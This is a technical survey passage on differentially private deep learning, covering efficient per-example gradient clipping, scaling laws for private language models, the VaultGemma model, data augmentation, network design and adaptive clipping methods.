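Large batches also take a lot of memory and time because DP-SGD needs the length of every example's gradient. A single gradient for a billion-parameter model fills 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so storing a thousand of them takes 4 terabytes. A program can process the batch in small pieces and add up the clipped gradients, which saves memory but not time.

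A more efficient method is possible because clipping requires only the length of each gradient. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) recounts that Goodfellow first showed how to get this length for a fully connected layer. Let a be the layer's input for one example and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for the layer's weights consists of the products of every entry of a with every entry of g, so its length is ‖a‖·‖g‖. For example, if a = (1, 2) and g = (3, 4), the weight gradient has entries 3, 4, 6 and 8, and its length is √125 = √5 × 5, or about 11.2.

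For text, each example has one a and one g per token, and the weight gradient is a sum over tokens. Li and colleagues extended the trick to this case:

‖gradient‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ·aₜ)(gₛ·gₜ),

where s and t run over the tokens. They called the method ghost clipping because the per-example gradient never appears in memory. A full step works as follows:

1. Run the batch forwards and backwards, and use the a's and g's to compute the length of each example's gradient.
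2. Multiply each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), treating this factor as a constant.
3. Run a second backward pass on the sum of these weighted losses. The result is the sum of the clipped gradients.
4. Add noise and update the parameters as usual.

Lee and Kifer had already introduced the reweighted loss, but their fast gradient clipping still built per-example gradients for one layer at a time. With ghost clipping, Li and colleagues trained large language models using almost the same memory as non-private training, though the method required an extra backward pass. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) adapted ghost clipping to the convolutional layers of image networks.

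Ghost clipping loses its advantage on long texts. It needs about 2L² numbers per example for a text of L tokens, while fast gradient clipping needs one number per weight in the layer (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*). For a layer with 1,152 inputs and 13,824 outputs, fast gradient clipping needs 16 million numbers. Ghost clipping needs 2 million at 1,024 tokens but 20 billion at 100,000 tokens. A later refinement picks whichever method needs fewer numbers for each layer, and another, called book-keeping, reduces the computation needed for the second backward pass.

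None of these methods should change accuracy by itself, because they compute the same clipped gradients as the plain algorithm, apart from rounding. They help only by making larger batches or longer training practical. Some newer methods change the algorithm. Ullah and colleagues estimate each gradient's length from about 32 random projections. If an estimate is too low, the clipped gradient can still be longer than C, so they adapted the privacy accounting, which then required only slightly more noise. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, they matched the usual results with up to 40% less memory. *FlashDP* (2025) clips each layer separately, which produces different gradients from clipping the whole vector.

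The standard trick also assumes that no layer is reused, but many language models use the same weight matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. The gradient of that matrix is the sum of two contributions, and adding their squared lengths omits the term that depends on their dot product. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) points out this assumption and proposes a variant, phantom clipping.

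Private training remains slower than non-private training even with good software. De and colleagues measured that each update to an ImageNet network took about nine times as much computing time, and Bao and Bindschaedler cite slowdowns of 10 to 30 times per epoch.

### Scaling laws for private language models

A fixed amount of computation can go into a larger model, larger batches or more steps. A well-known rule for ordinary language models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues worked out what replaces this rule under differential privacy.

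They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Each example was a sequence of 512 tokens, and they assumed each person contributed one. They tried three learning rates and 18 noise-to-batch ratios, from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, as well as training without noise. Every run used batches of 1,024 and lasted up to 128,000 steps.

McKenna and colleagues did not target a particular ε in any of these runs. Like Sander and colleagues, they assumed that the loss depends on the noise-to-batch ratio and not on the batch size that produced it. This let them calculate afterwards which combinations of batch size, dataset size and ε would give each ratio, so a single set of runs could cover many privacy budgets.

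To turn the measurements into predictions, they first smoothed each training curve with a rolling average, then adjusted the values so that loss never rose with more steps or fell with more noise. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps, to each combination of model size and noise. They then interpolated between the measured model sizes, step counts and noise ratios on logarithmic scales. They also tried fitting a single formula to all the data, but the loss followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, which simple formulas did not capture well.

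To plan a training run, one lists all combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that fit the compute budget. A run takes approximately 6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per sequence × steps arithmetic operations. For each combination, a privacy accountant computes the noise-to-batch ratio and the fitted function predicts the loss. One then picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

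McKenna and colleagues compared the result with three plausible configurations for a dataset of 10 million people, each costing 10¹⁹ operations:

| Model | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, 335 million parameters | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| BERT-Medium, 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| BERT-Tiny, 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

The first is close to what the rule for ordinary training recommends, and it did very badly at most privacy budgets. Someone who knows only that private training benefits from large batches might choose the last. The best configuration for 2 × 10¹⁸ operations matched the best of these three at any reasonable ε, a fivefold saving in compute. Compared with BERT-Large, the saving was more than a hundredfold. The saving depends on how bad the baseline is, so the fivefold figure is the fairer estimate of what an experienced practitioner would save.

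At 10²² operations, the best private model had around 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under the ordinary rule for non-private training. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives almost no privacy guarantee, the best allocation was closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for training without privacy. The exact choice is not critical, because many configurations came within 1% of the lowest loss. Among these, a smaller model is sensible because it takes less compute to run after training.

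The point at which more computation stops helping much depends on the dataset and ε:

| People in the dataset | ε | Useful compute limit (operations) | Loss at the limit | Best model size | Best batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 |
| 1 million | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.82 | 49 million | 190,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 |
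| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.23 | 330 million | 880,000 |

In the middle of this table, training on ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as a sixteenfold increase in ε. With 10 million people, ε = 4 gives the same loss as ε = 64 does with 1 million. For an organisation that can collect more data, doing so is therefore much better than weakening the privacy guarantee.

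The limit exists because a larger batch eventually stops lowering the noise-to-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues cite a rough estimate of N√(ε/T) for the batch size where returns diminish. For N = 10 million people, ε = 4 and T = 11,000 steps, this gives about 190,000, close to the 220,000 in the table. Past this point, only more data or a larger ε lowers the ratio much. When the batch is small, these changes help little without more computation.

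The assumption behind the method was only partly true. In a check with the smallest model at a noise-to-batch ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, batches of 128 reached a loss of 3.59, better than the 4.06 reached with batches of 8,192. Räisä and colleagues' argument implies that the larger batches should have done at least as well, because they had the same privacy noise and less sampling error. Sander and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and suggested that sampling noise itself helps. McKenna and colleagues ruled out poorly chosen learning rates and overfitting as causes, and reproduced the effect in separate software. They found it was weaker in a larger model but have no explanation for it.

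Predictions based on batches of 1,024 may therefore be somewhat optimistic for batches of several hundred thousand. The error is probably modest, since batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave very similar curves. Small batches are still not a good choice for private training, because at a strict ε they usually cannot reach the same noise-to-batch ratio.

### VaultGemma

Google tested these ideas at a larger scale in 2025 with VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model. When it was released, it was the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start, and no 2026 paper appears to describe a larger one. VaultGemma used the same training data as the non-private Gemma 2, which consisted of 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles.

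The team first refined the scaling laws. For each combination of model size and noise, they trained with seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to find the best one. They also did separate training runs of five lengths, whereas McKenna and colleagues had taken intermediate losses from a single long run. The final model's loss was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction.

With the settings given earlier (100,000 steps, σ = 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences, for ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰), the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. The team chose short sequences because they need less computation, which left more for larger batches. Training ran on 2,048 Google TPU chips. Each chip handled four sequences at a time and added up the gradients from 64 rounds before each update. The software computed per-example gradients in parallel, without ghost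 clipping.

The batch size is what makes this much noise tolerable. The noise-to-batch ratio is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁶. With a billion parameters, the length of the noise vector is this ratio times C times the square root of a billion:

1.19 × 10⁻⁶ × 31,600 × C ≈ 0.04 C.

The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, and often much less because gradients from different examples partly cancel. With a batch of 1,024 and the same σ, the noise would have length 19C, at least 19 times the length of the average gradient. Smaller batches sample each sequence less often, which permits a lower σ. But keeping the noise constant with a batch 500 times smaller would require a σ 500 times smaller, and σ cannot go much below 0.6 because of the privacy wall.

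VaultGemma's σ is also well below 2, the level at which Sander and colleagues found that larger batches stop helping much. Compute, rather than privacy, therefore probably limited its batches to half a million sequences.

The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019. The scores are percentages:

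| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. That comparison is fair for ARC-Easy, but it overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where the model trails GPT-2 by nearly 9 points, and understates it on TriviaQA. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, by 28.5 points, which is plausible because private training makes it hard to learn a fact that appears in only a few sequences. But Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so its lead doesn't cleanly measure the utility lost to private training. A non-private model trained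 with VaultGemma's exact design and data would be a better comparison.

The team also tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, which could differ by up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text, while VaultGemma reproduced none. If we treat the samples as independent, VaultGemma's true rate is very likely below three in a million. This is good evidence against verbatim copying under this test, but the test doesn't cover attacks that only try to establish whether a text was in the training data.

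### When a document appears more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to single sequences, which the team made by sampling documents and packing them together. A short document that appears once, inside one sequence, gets the full protection of ε = 2. But the sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

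The earlier rule for several records from one person also applies to a document that appears in several sequences. With two sequences, the document's guarantee is ε = 4 and δ of about 10⁻⁸. With seven, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14 and δ of about 9 × 10⁻⁴. A calculation specific to the training run could give somewhat better numbers, but ε = 14 is above the range that Ponomareva and colleagues consider reasonable.

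Long documents have the same problem without any copying. A text of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, which gives ε = 20 and a δ above one half, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The same applies to a phone number that appears on dozens of different web pages. Sequence-level differential privacy allows the model to learn what many sequences have in common, whether that is a widely known fact or a widely copied secret. Removing duplicates before training would help with exact copies. Protecting everything one person wrote would require grouping the data by author, which is rarely possible for web text.

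The memorisation test sampled broadly across the training data and did not single out repeated text, where the guarantee is weakest.

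## Data augmentation, network design and fixed features

Larger batches and more data reduce the noise in each step. A model can also learn more from the same noisy steps if the training images, the network or its input features suit private training better. De and colleagues combined several such changes in 2022 and measured what each one added. They trained a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and tested it on images held out from the training set:

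| Change, on top of those above it | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: no normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8% | |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Averaging the weights over training | 79.7% | 1.3 |

With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies, the network reached 81.4% accuracy on the official test images, up from the previous best of 71.7% at a similar ε. The same network exceeds 95% in ordinary training, so a gap of about 14 points remained.

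### Augmentation multiplicity

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of an image, such as crops and mirror images, that keep the same label. Ordinary training draws one new random copy each time it uses an image. When De and colleagues did this with DP-SGD, accuracy fell, even on the training images. They think the random changes make the gradients more variable, so training needs more steps, but privacy limits how many it can take.

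Using several copies at every step averages out this variation, but the obvious way to do it costs privacy. If a program clips the gradient of each copy separately and adds them all up, an image with K copies can change the sum by up to KC, and the noise must be K times larger. De and colleagues' method, augmentation multiplicity, averages before clipping:

1. Make K randomly altered copies of each image in the batch.
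2. Compute a gradient for every copy.
3. Average the K gradients of each image into one vector.
4. Clip that vector to length C.
5. Sum over the images and add noise as usual.

Each image still contributes a single vector of length at most C, so neither σ nor ε has to change.

Averaging the copies' gradients before clipping can also reduce the damage from clipping. Suppose that the clipping norm C is 1 and that two copies of an image have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), which agree on the first parameter and disagree on the second. With one copy per step, clipping shrinks (1, 2) to (0.45, 0.89), which is still largest in the parameter on which the copies disagree. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), which needs no clipping, so the first component is 1 instead of 0.45, with the same amount of noise.

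This takes more computation, because every image needs K gradients. In *Differentially private training of residual networks with scale normalisation*, Klause, Ziller and colleagues (2022) used De and colleagues' techniques to train a 16-layer network in 16 hours on two processors. Without those techniques, a nine-layer network of similar size took 22 minutes to train on one processor, but was about 10 points less accurate.

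More copies help only up to a point. De and colleagues saw accuracy rise up to 32 copies, but in *DP-Mix*, Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023) got 78.8% with 16 copies and no more than 78.6% with 24 to 36. Sander and colleagues found that mild alterations work best. The standard random crop for ImageNet can keep as little as 8% of a picture, while their version only shifts the picture slightly, mirrors it at random and adds some jitter. In their low-compute trials, eight such copies gave accuracy 2.3 to 3 points higher than the four copies in De and colleagues' recipe.

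### Mixing copies and averaging weights

Mixup is a popular augmentation that blends two training images and their labels:

x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)x₁ and y = λy₀ + (1 − λ)y₁,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Under DP-SGD, an image could then affect two terms of the gradient sum, its own and that of the blend, so the noise has to double. Bao and colleagues tried this by clipping images in pairs. Pairing alone cut accuracy from 72.5% to 49.7%, and mixup recovered only 0.4 points.

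DP-Mix blends altered copies of the same image. It makes 16 copies, blends randomly chosen pairs of them into about 16 more, and averages all the gradients before clipping. The blends keep the original label because all the copies share it. At ε = 8, DP-Mix raised accuracy over plain augmentation multiplicity from 78.7% to 79.8% on CIFAR-10, from 39.2% to 40.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 89.7% to 90.8% on satellite images. Using 32 plain copies reached only 78.4% on CIFAR-10, so the larger number of copies doesn't explain the gain. At ε = 1, the gains were between 0.3 and 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

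Bao and Bindschaedler retested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer Wide-ResNet:

| ε | Baseline | Augmentation multiplicity | DP-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2% | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 77.8% | 78.5% |

The benefit nearly disappears at ε = 0.1, where the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. This is likely because averaging copies reduces the variation from augmentation but not the privacy noise, which is by far the bigger problem at such a small ε.

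Weight averaging, the last change in De and colleagues' list, is much cheaper. The program keeps a second set of parameters θ̄ and updates it after each step by

θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ,

with β slightly below 1. The noise of individual steps partly cancels in this average. There is no extra privacy cost, because the usual accounting already covers the release of every intermediate model. The choice of β matters, though. De and colleagues' ImageNet recipe used 0.99999, which averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps, more than the 72,000 steps of the whole run. In Sander and colleagues' trials, lowering β to 0.999, or roughly the last 1,000 steps, added a little over a point.

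### Augmentation beyond image classification

Bao and Bindschaedler consider it unclear whether augmentation multiplicity helps outside computer vision, and no published experiment appears to have measured its effect on text alone. *Privately generating tabular data using language models* (2023) used the method to train a language model on table rows, but did not isolate its effect. The closest recent evidence comes from *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026), which trains models to match images with captions. Adding one altered version of each non-matching example improved matching in both directions, and the type of alteration made little difference. This is encouraging for augmentation in general, but the experiment did not test averaging gradients before clipping on text.

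*Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) applies a related idea to image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, so its loss on an image depends on the noise drawn. Averaging over several draws for each image provably reduces the variance of that loss. Augmentation multiplicity lacks this guarantee for the original loss because it also changes the training images.

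Compute is a further difficulty for large language models. Sixteen copies of every text would take about 16 times the computation. When compute is the limit, as it probably was for VaultGemma, that computation could be used for a larger batch instead.

### Normalisation without the batch

Deep networks are hard to train if the outputs of their layers, called activations, grow or shrink too much from one layer to the next. Most image networks prevent this with batch normalisation, which takes each channel (the outputs of one filter), subtracts its mean over the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation.

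Batch normalisation makes the activations for one image depend on every other image in the batch. Removing one record therefore changes the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient to C no longer limits that record's total effect to C. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) proposed a way to combine batch normalisation with DP-SGD, but later work mostly replaced batch normalisation instead.

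The usual replacement for batch normalisation is group normalisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation within a single image. De and colleagues split the channels into 16 groups, so a layer with 64 channels has four per group, and normalised each group separately. Their experiment found a gain of 15.5 points over a network with no normalisation, which shows how much a deep network needs normalisation but doesn't show that group normalisation is better than batch normalisation.

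Weight standardisation rescales the weights instead of the activations. For each output channel, it subtracts the mean of the incoming weights and divides by their standard deviation. It uses only the parameters, so it creates no link between examples. De et al. and later Sander et al. got their best ImageNet results with a network that standardises its weights and is designed to work without batch normalisation.

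### Activation functions and the order of layers

Each layer's output normally passes through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, however large. *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues, 2020) found that activations grow very large during DP-SGD training. Large activations produce long gradients, so clipping discards more information.

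They replaced ReLU with a bounded function, the tempered sigmoid:

φ(x) = s/(1 + e^(−Tx)) − o.

Here s sets the range of outputs, T the steepness and o the offset. Setting s = T = 2 and o = 1 gives the tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Bounded outputs help by limiting the length of the gradient. For a two-class logistic classifier with steepness T and input features z, this length is at most |T|·‖z‖. If z consists of 100 tanh outputs, ‖z‖ cannot exceed 10, whereas ReLU outputs have no such limit.

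On CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53, the bounded activation function raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.0%. The same network reached 76.6% without privacy, so the gap between private and non-private accuracy fell from 15 points to 10.6. On MNIST at ε = 2.93, the gap fell from 2.4 points to 0.9. These networks were small and had no normalisation layers. Normalisation also limits the size of activations, which may be why ReLU still worked in the more accurate networks of 2022.

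The order of the layers also affects accuracy. A typical network applies a convolution, then normalisation, then ReLU. Sander and colleagues put ReLU before normalisation, as earlier work had recommended for ordinary training, and accuracy under private training rose significantly. With the usual order, augmentation multiplicity gave them no benefit.

Bao and Bindschaedler tested the order separately in the two paths of a residual block, the basic unit of these networks. The main path contains the convolutions, the shortcut carries the block's input around them, and the block adds the two results.

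| First on main path | First on shortcut | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 8 with augmentation multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Normalisation | 25.6% | 43.1% | 65.7% | 68.9% |
| Normalisation | ReLU | 29.5% | 44.7% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| ReLU | ReLU | 32.2% | 52.8% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| ReLU | Normalisation | 32.6% | 53.0% | 74.1% | 78.1% |

Their survey of earlier work describes the finding the other way round, but these measurements clearly favour ReLU first on the main path. Unlike augmentation, the better order still adds 7 points at ε = 0.1, and it adds no overhead. Augmentation multiplicity did help with the usual order here, but only by 3 points, about half its gain with ReLU first. The best order also raised DP-Mix from 78.5% to 79.8%, the highest accuracy in the retest for training from scratch.

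Klause and colleagues made another change to the residual block. The block adds normalised activations from the main path to unnormalised ones from the shortcut, so the two are on different scales. Their fix, ScaleNorm, normalises the sum. Combined with De and colleagues' techniques, it raised a 16-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.25% to 82.5% at ε = 8. In the nine-layer network the gain was only 0.4 to 0.6 points, about the same as in non-private training. Bao and Bindschaedler also found a gain of about a point with their baseline, but with the best layer order ScaleNorm lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 73.0%.

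### Features that need no training

A network trained from scratch has to learn even simple features, such as edges, from noisy gradients. Tramèr and Boneh avoid this by using a scattering network, whose filters are fixed. The filters are wavelets, small wave-like patterns at several scales and eight angles. The scattering network measures how strongly each part of an image matches each pattern, then filters the results a second time. Its output changes little when the image shifts or rotates slightly. Because the filters are fixed and each image is processed separately, this step uses none of the privacy budget. DP-SGD trains only the classifier on top.

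For CIFAR-10, the scattering network turns the 3,072 numbers in an image into 243 × 8 × 8 = 15,552 features. These features need normalisation. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, a linear classifier reached 58.0% accuracy on the raw features, 67.8% with group normalisation, and 70.7% when the features were normalised by their mean and variance over the training set. The last gain was enough to justify the small privacy loss from estimating those statistics with noise. At ε = 3, a small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3%, and the linear classifier reached 67.0%.

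Tramèr and Boneh found that the scattering models stood out because they learned faster at the low learning rates private training requires, even without noise. A model that needs fewer steps has an advantage when ε is small. They also tested whether the scattering models did better because they had fewer parameters, and rejected this explanation. Shrinking their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had made little difference, and on MNIST the linear classifier, with 40,000 parameters, beat a convolutional network with 26,000.

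The disadvantage is a low ceiling. The linear classifier reaches only 71.1% on CIFAR-10 without any privacy, so a larger ε soon stops helping. Bao and Bindschaedler compared the convolutional version with a Wide-ResNet trained with augmentation multiplicity:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering features | 60.9% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Wide-ResNet with augmentation multiplicity | 56.8% | 62.9% | 69.5% | 78.7% |

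The Wide-ResNet figures match those in the DP-Mix experiments and differ slightly from the retest's other runs. The two methods are equally accurate at about ε = 4. More data also favours learned features. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments at ε = 3, an ordinary convolutional network needed about ten times as many private images to outperform the scattering features.

Scattering models are also easier to tune, which helps when every trial on private data uses some of the privacy budget. Across the settings Tramèr and Boneh tried on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, even the worst linear classifier on scattering features (59.5% accuracy) beat the best ordinary network (59.2%).

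The crossover at ε = 4 is specific to CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) compared similar models on medical images using AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. On one dataset, a small convolutional network using scattering features scored 67.4% at ε = 8, compared with 57.7% for a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch. The scattering model also scored higher without privacy (69.3% against 62.0%), so DP-SGD does not explain most of the Wide-ResNet's deficit on that dataset.

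### Results from scratch since 2022

Since then, accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved mainly at small ε. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports 64.4% at ε = 1, 71.1% at ε = 3 and 72.8% at ε = 8 for a method that updates only some of the parameters. Its ε = 1 result is 3.5 points above that of the retested scattering features, though the experiments were not matched, and its ε = 8 result is far below De and colleagues' 81.4%. Pretraining on computer-generated random patterns, which uses no real images, gave higher accuracy at ε = 1, reaching 72.5% in Bao and Bindschaedler's retest.

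The 2022 results still appear to be the best for DP-SGD at ε = 8. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) uses De and colleagues' 81.4% as the best result for DP-SGD training from scratch, although Klause and colleagues' 82.5% is slightly higher.

On ImageNet, too, Sander and colleagues' 39.2% at ε = 8 is still the best result. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) came close with a different optimiser. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports 24.6% for DP-SGD and 27.3% for its own optimiser, with four augmented copies per image and the same batch size as Sander and colleagues. Those runs lasted only 120 epochs, or about 4,700 steps, compared with 18,000 steps in Sander and colleagues' 2022 run, which probably explains much of the gap from 39.2%.

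## How individual gradients are clipped

Bounded activations and normalisation keep gradients short, so clipping discards less of them. Other methods change the clipping step itself, by adjusting the clipping norm C during training or replacing the rule that shortens long gradients.

### The cost of a wrong clipping norm

Clipping alone can keep gradient descent from reaching the optimum. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and is trained on three data points, 0, 0 and 3, to minimise the mean of ½(θ − x)². Each example's gradient is θ − x, so the best θ is the mean of the data, 1. At θ = 1 the gradients are 1, 1 and −2. With C = 1 and no noise, clipping turns the −2 into −1, so the average becomes 1/3 instead of 0 and descent moves θ away from the optimum. It stops at θ = 0.5, where the clipped gradients 0.5, 0.5 and −1 cancel, so more steps do not bring θ closer to 1.

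For any C up to 2, gradient descent stops at C/2. With C = 0.2, it stops at 0.1, close to the median of the data. It reaches the optimum when C is at least 2, but the privacy noise grows in proportion to C, so C = 10 adds five times as much noise as C = 2 without removing any more bias.

In larger problems, too, a fixed C limits how close training gets to the optimum. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood trades off against C and the speed of training. Such theory does not reliably predict the best C, though. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, note that theory implies a smaller C for stronger privacy, but a larger C did better in their private fine-tuning experiments.

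### When clipping bias is harmless

Long gradients do less damage when they balance one another. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, made this precise. Let ∇f be the true gradient and ξ the difference between one example's gradient and ∇f. If ξ and −ξ are equally likely, the expected clipped gradient ḡ satisfies

⟨∇f, ḡ⟩ ≥ P(‖ξ‖ < C/4) · ‖∇f‖ · min(‖∇f‖, ¾C).

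When the right side is positive, the average step points in a direction that lowers the loss, even if clipping shortens almost every gradient. This helps explain why very small clipping norms often work.

The probability on the right matters as much as the symmetry. With data points −3 and 3 and C = 1, the gradients are symmetric around their mean, but neither is within C/4 of it. The clipped gradients are 1 and −1 at every θ between −2 and 2, so training can stall anywhere in that range, although only θ = 0 is optimal.

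Symmetry is not always necessary. A skew towards the true gradient speeds up training, and a large group of well-classified examples does no harm if their gradients are scattered evenly around zero. Clipping causes problems when a few long gradients oppose many short ones, as with the data 0, 0 and 3.

Chen and colleagues projected gradients from two datasets onto random planes to see which case real training resembles. The distributions were lopsided at the start but soon became symmetric. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look bell-shaped whatever the original shape. For asymmetric cases, they proposed adding Gaussian noise to each gradient before clipping, which provably reduces the bias. The extra noise uses no extra privacy budget, but it makes the gradients more variable, and its size is an additional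 hyperparameter.

Making gradients less variable also reduces the bias. *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) averages each example's gradients over the last k versions of the model, then clips the average. As in augmentation multiplicity, each example still contributes one vector of length at most C.

### Letting the gradients set C

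In 2021, Galen Andrew and colleagues proposed keeping C near a chosen quantile of the gradient norms, such as the median. After each batch, the program estimates the fraction b of gradients no longer than C, with noise added to the count, and updates

C ← C · exp(−λ(b − p)),

where p is the target fraction and λ a step size. If too many gradients are short, C falls.

The count uses some privacy, because it is a second noisy release from the same batch. Let σ_g be the noise multiplier for the gradients and σ_b the standard deviation of the noise on the count. Together they are as private as a single release with noise multiplier σ, where

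1/σ² = 1/σ_g² + 1/(2σ_b)².

With 1,000 examples, σ = 1 and σ_b = 50, the estimated fraction is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and the gradient noise needs to rise by only 0.005%.

Quantile clipping removes the need to tune a fixed C, but it introduces p, λ, σ_b and a starting value. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2023) both criticise it for adding these hyperparameters.

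Adaptive clipping can also make the bias worse. With the data 0, 0 and 3, the median gradient norm is θ whenever θ lies between 0 and 1.5. Setting C to the median turns the gradients into θ, θ and −θ, so θ falls, and C falls with it, until both approach 0. The third example then has almost no influence on the result. In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) warn that the threshold can shrink in this way at the expense of minority groups, and propose a lower bound on C. In this example, a lower bound of 1 would bring θ back to 0.5.

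*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains similar information without a separate count. A gradient shorter than C leaves part of its permitted length unused, so SlaClip appends K extra coordinates to each clipped gradient. The shorter the gradient, the more of these coordinates it fills, from none for a gradient of length C to all K for a zero gradient, with values up to C/√K. The extended vector never exceeds length C, so DP-SGD can add its usual noise to the sum of these vectors with the same privacy guarantee. The model update uses the original coordinates, and the extra ones give a rough, noisy distribution of gradient norms.

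This distribution is quite precise, since the noise on each extra coordinate is equivalent to miscounting about σ√K examples, or about two when σ = 1 and K = 5. But quantile clipping already uses almost none of its privacy budget on its count in large batches, so the privacy saving matters mainly in small ones. SlaClip also improves on quantile clipping by replacing the fixed target p with one that changes as near-zero gradients become common late in training. At matched privacy budgets, it had the best or second-best private accuracy in every setting tested. It was also less sensitive to the starting value of C, and Zou and colleagues describe it as needing little tuning for each task.

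*GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) clips gradients in a coordinate system fitted to their distribution. It estimates this distribution from noisy gradients already released during training, so the estimate causes no additional privacy loss.

### Replacing the clipping rule

Automatic clipping dispenses with C altogether. Bu and colleagues replace each gradient g by

g / (‖g‖ + r), with r = 0.01.

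The result always has length below 1, so the usual privacy accountant applies and the method uses no extra privacy budget. A separate clipping threshold C would be redundant because it would multiply both the gradients and the noise. In plain SGD, only its product with the learning rate would matter, and in optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the typical size of past gradients, it would cancel out.

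Standard clipping behaves much the same way when C is small enough to shorten most gradients. In an ImageNet experiment that Bu and colleagues reproduce, a learning rate of 8 gave 45% accuracy at C = 1 but 0.1% at C = 10. Lowering the learning rate to 0.8 restored the 45% at C = 10. Much of the apparent sensitivity to C therefore comes from changing C without adjusting the learning rate. At C = 100, however, no learning rate gave more than 24%. Bu and colleagues give no ε for this experiment, so the 45% is not comparable with the results from scratch above.

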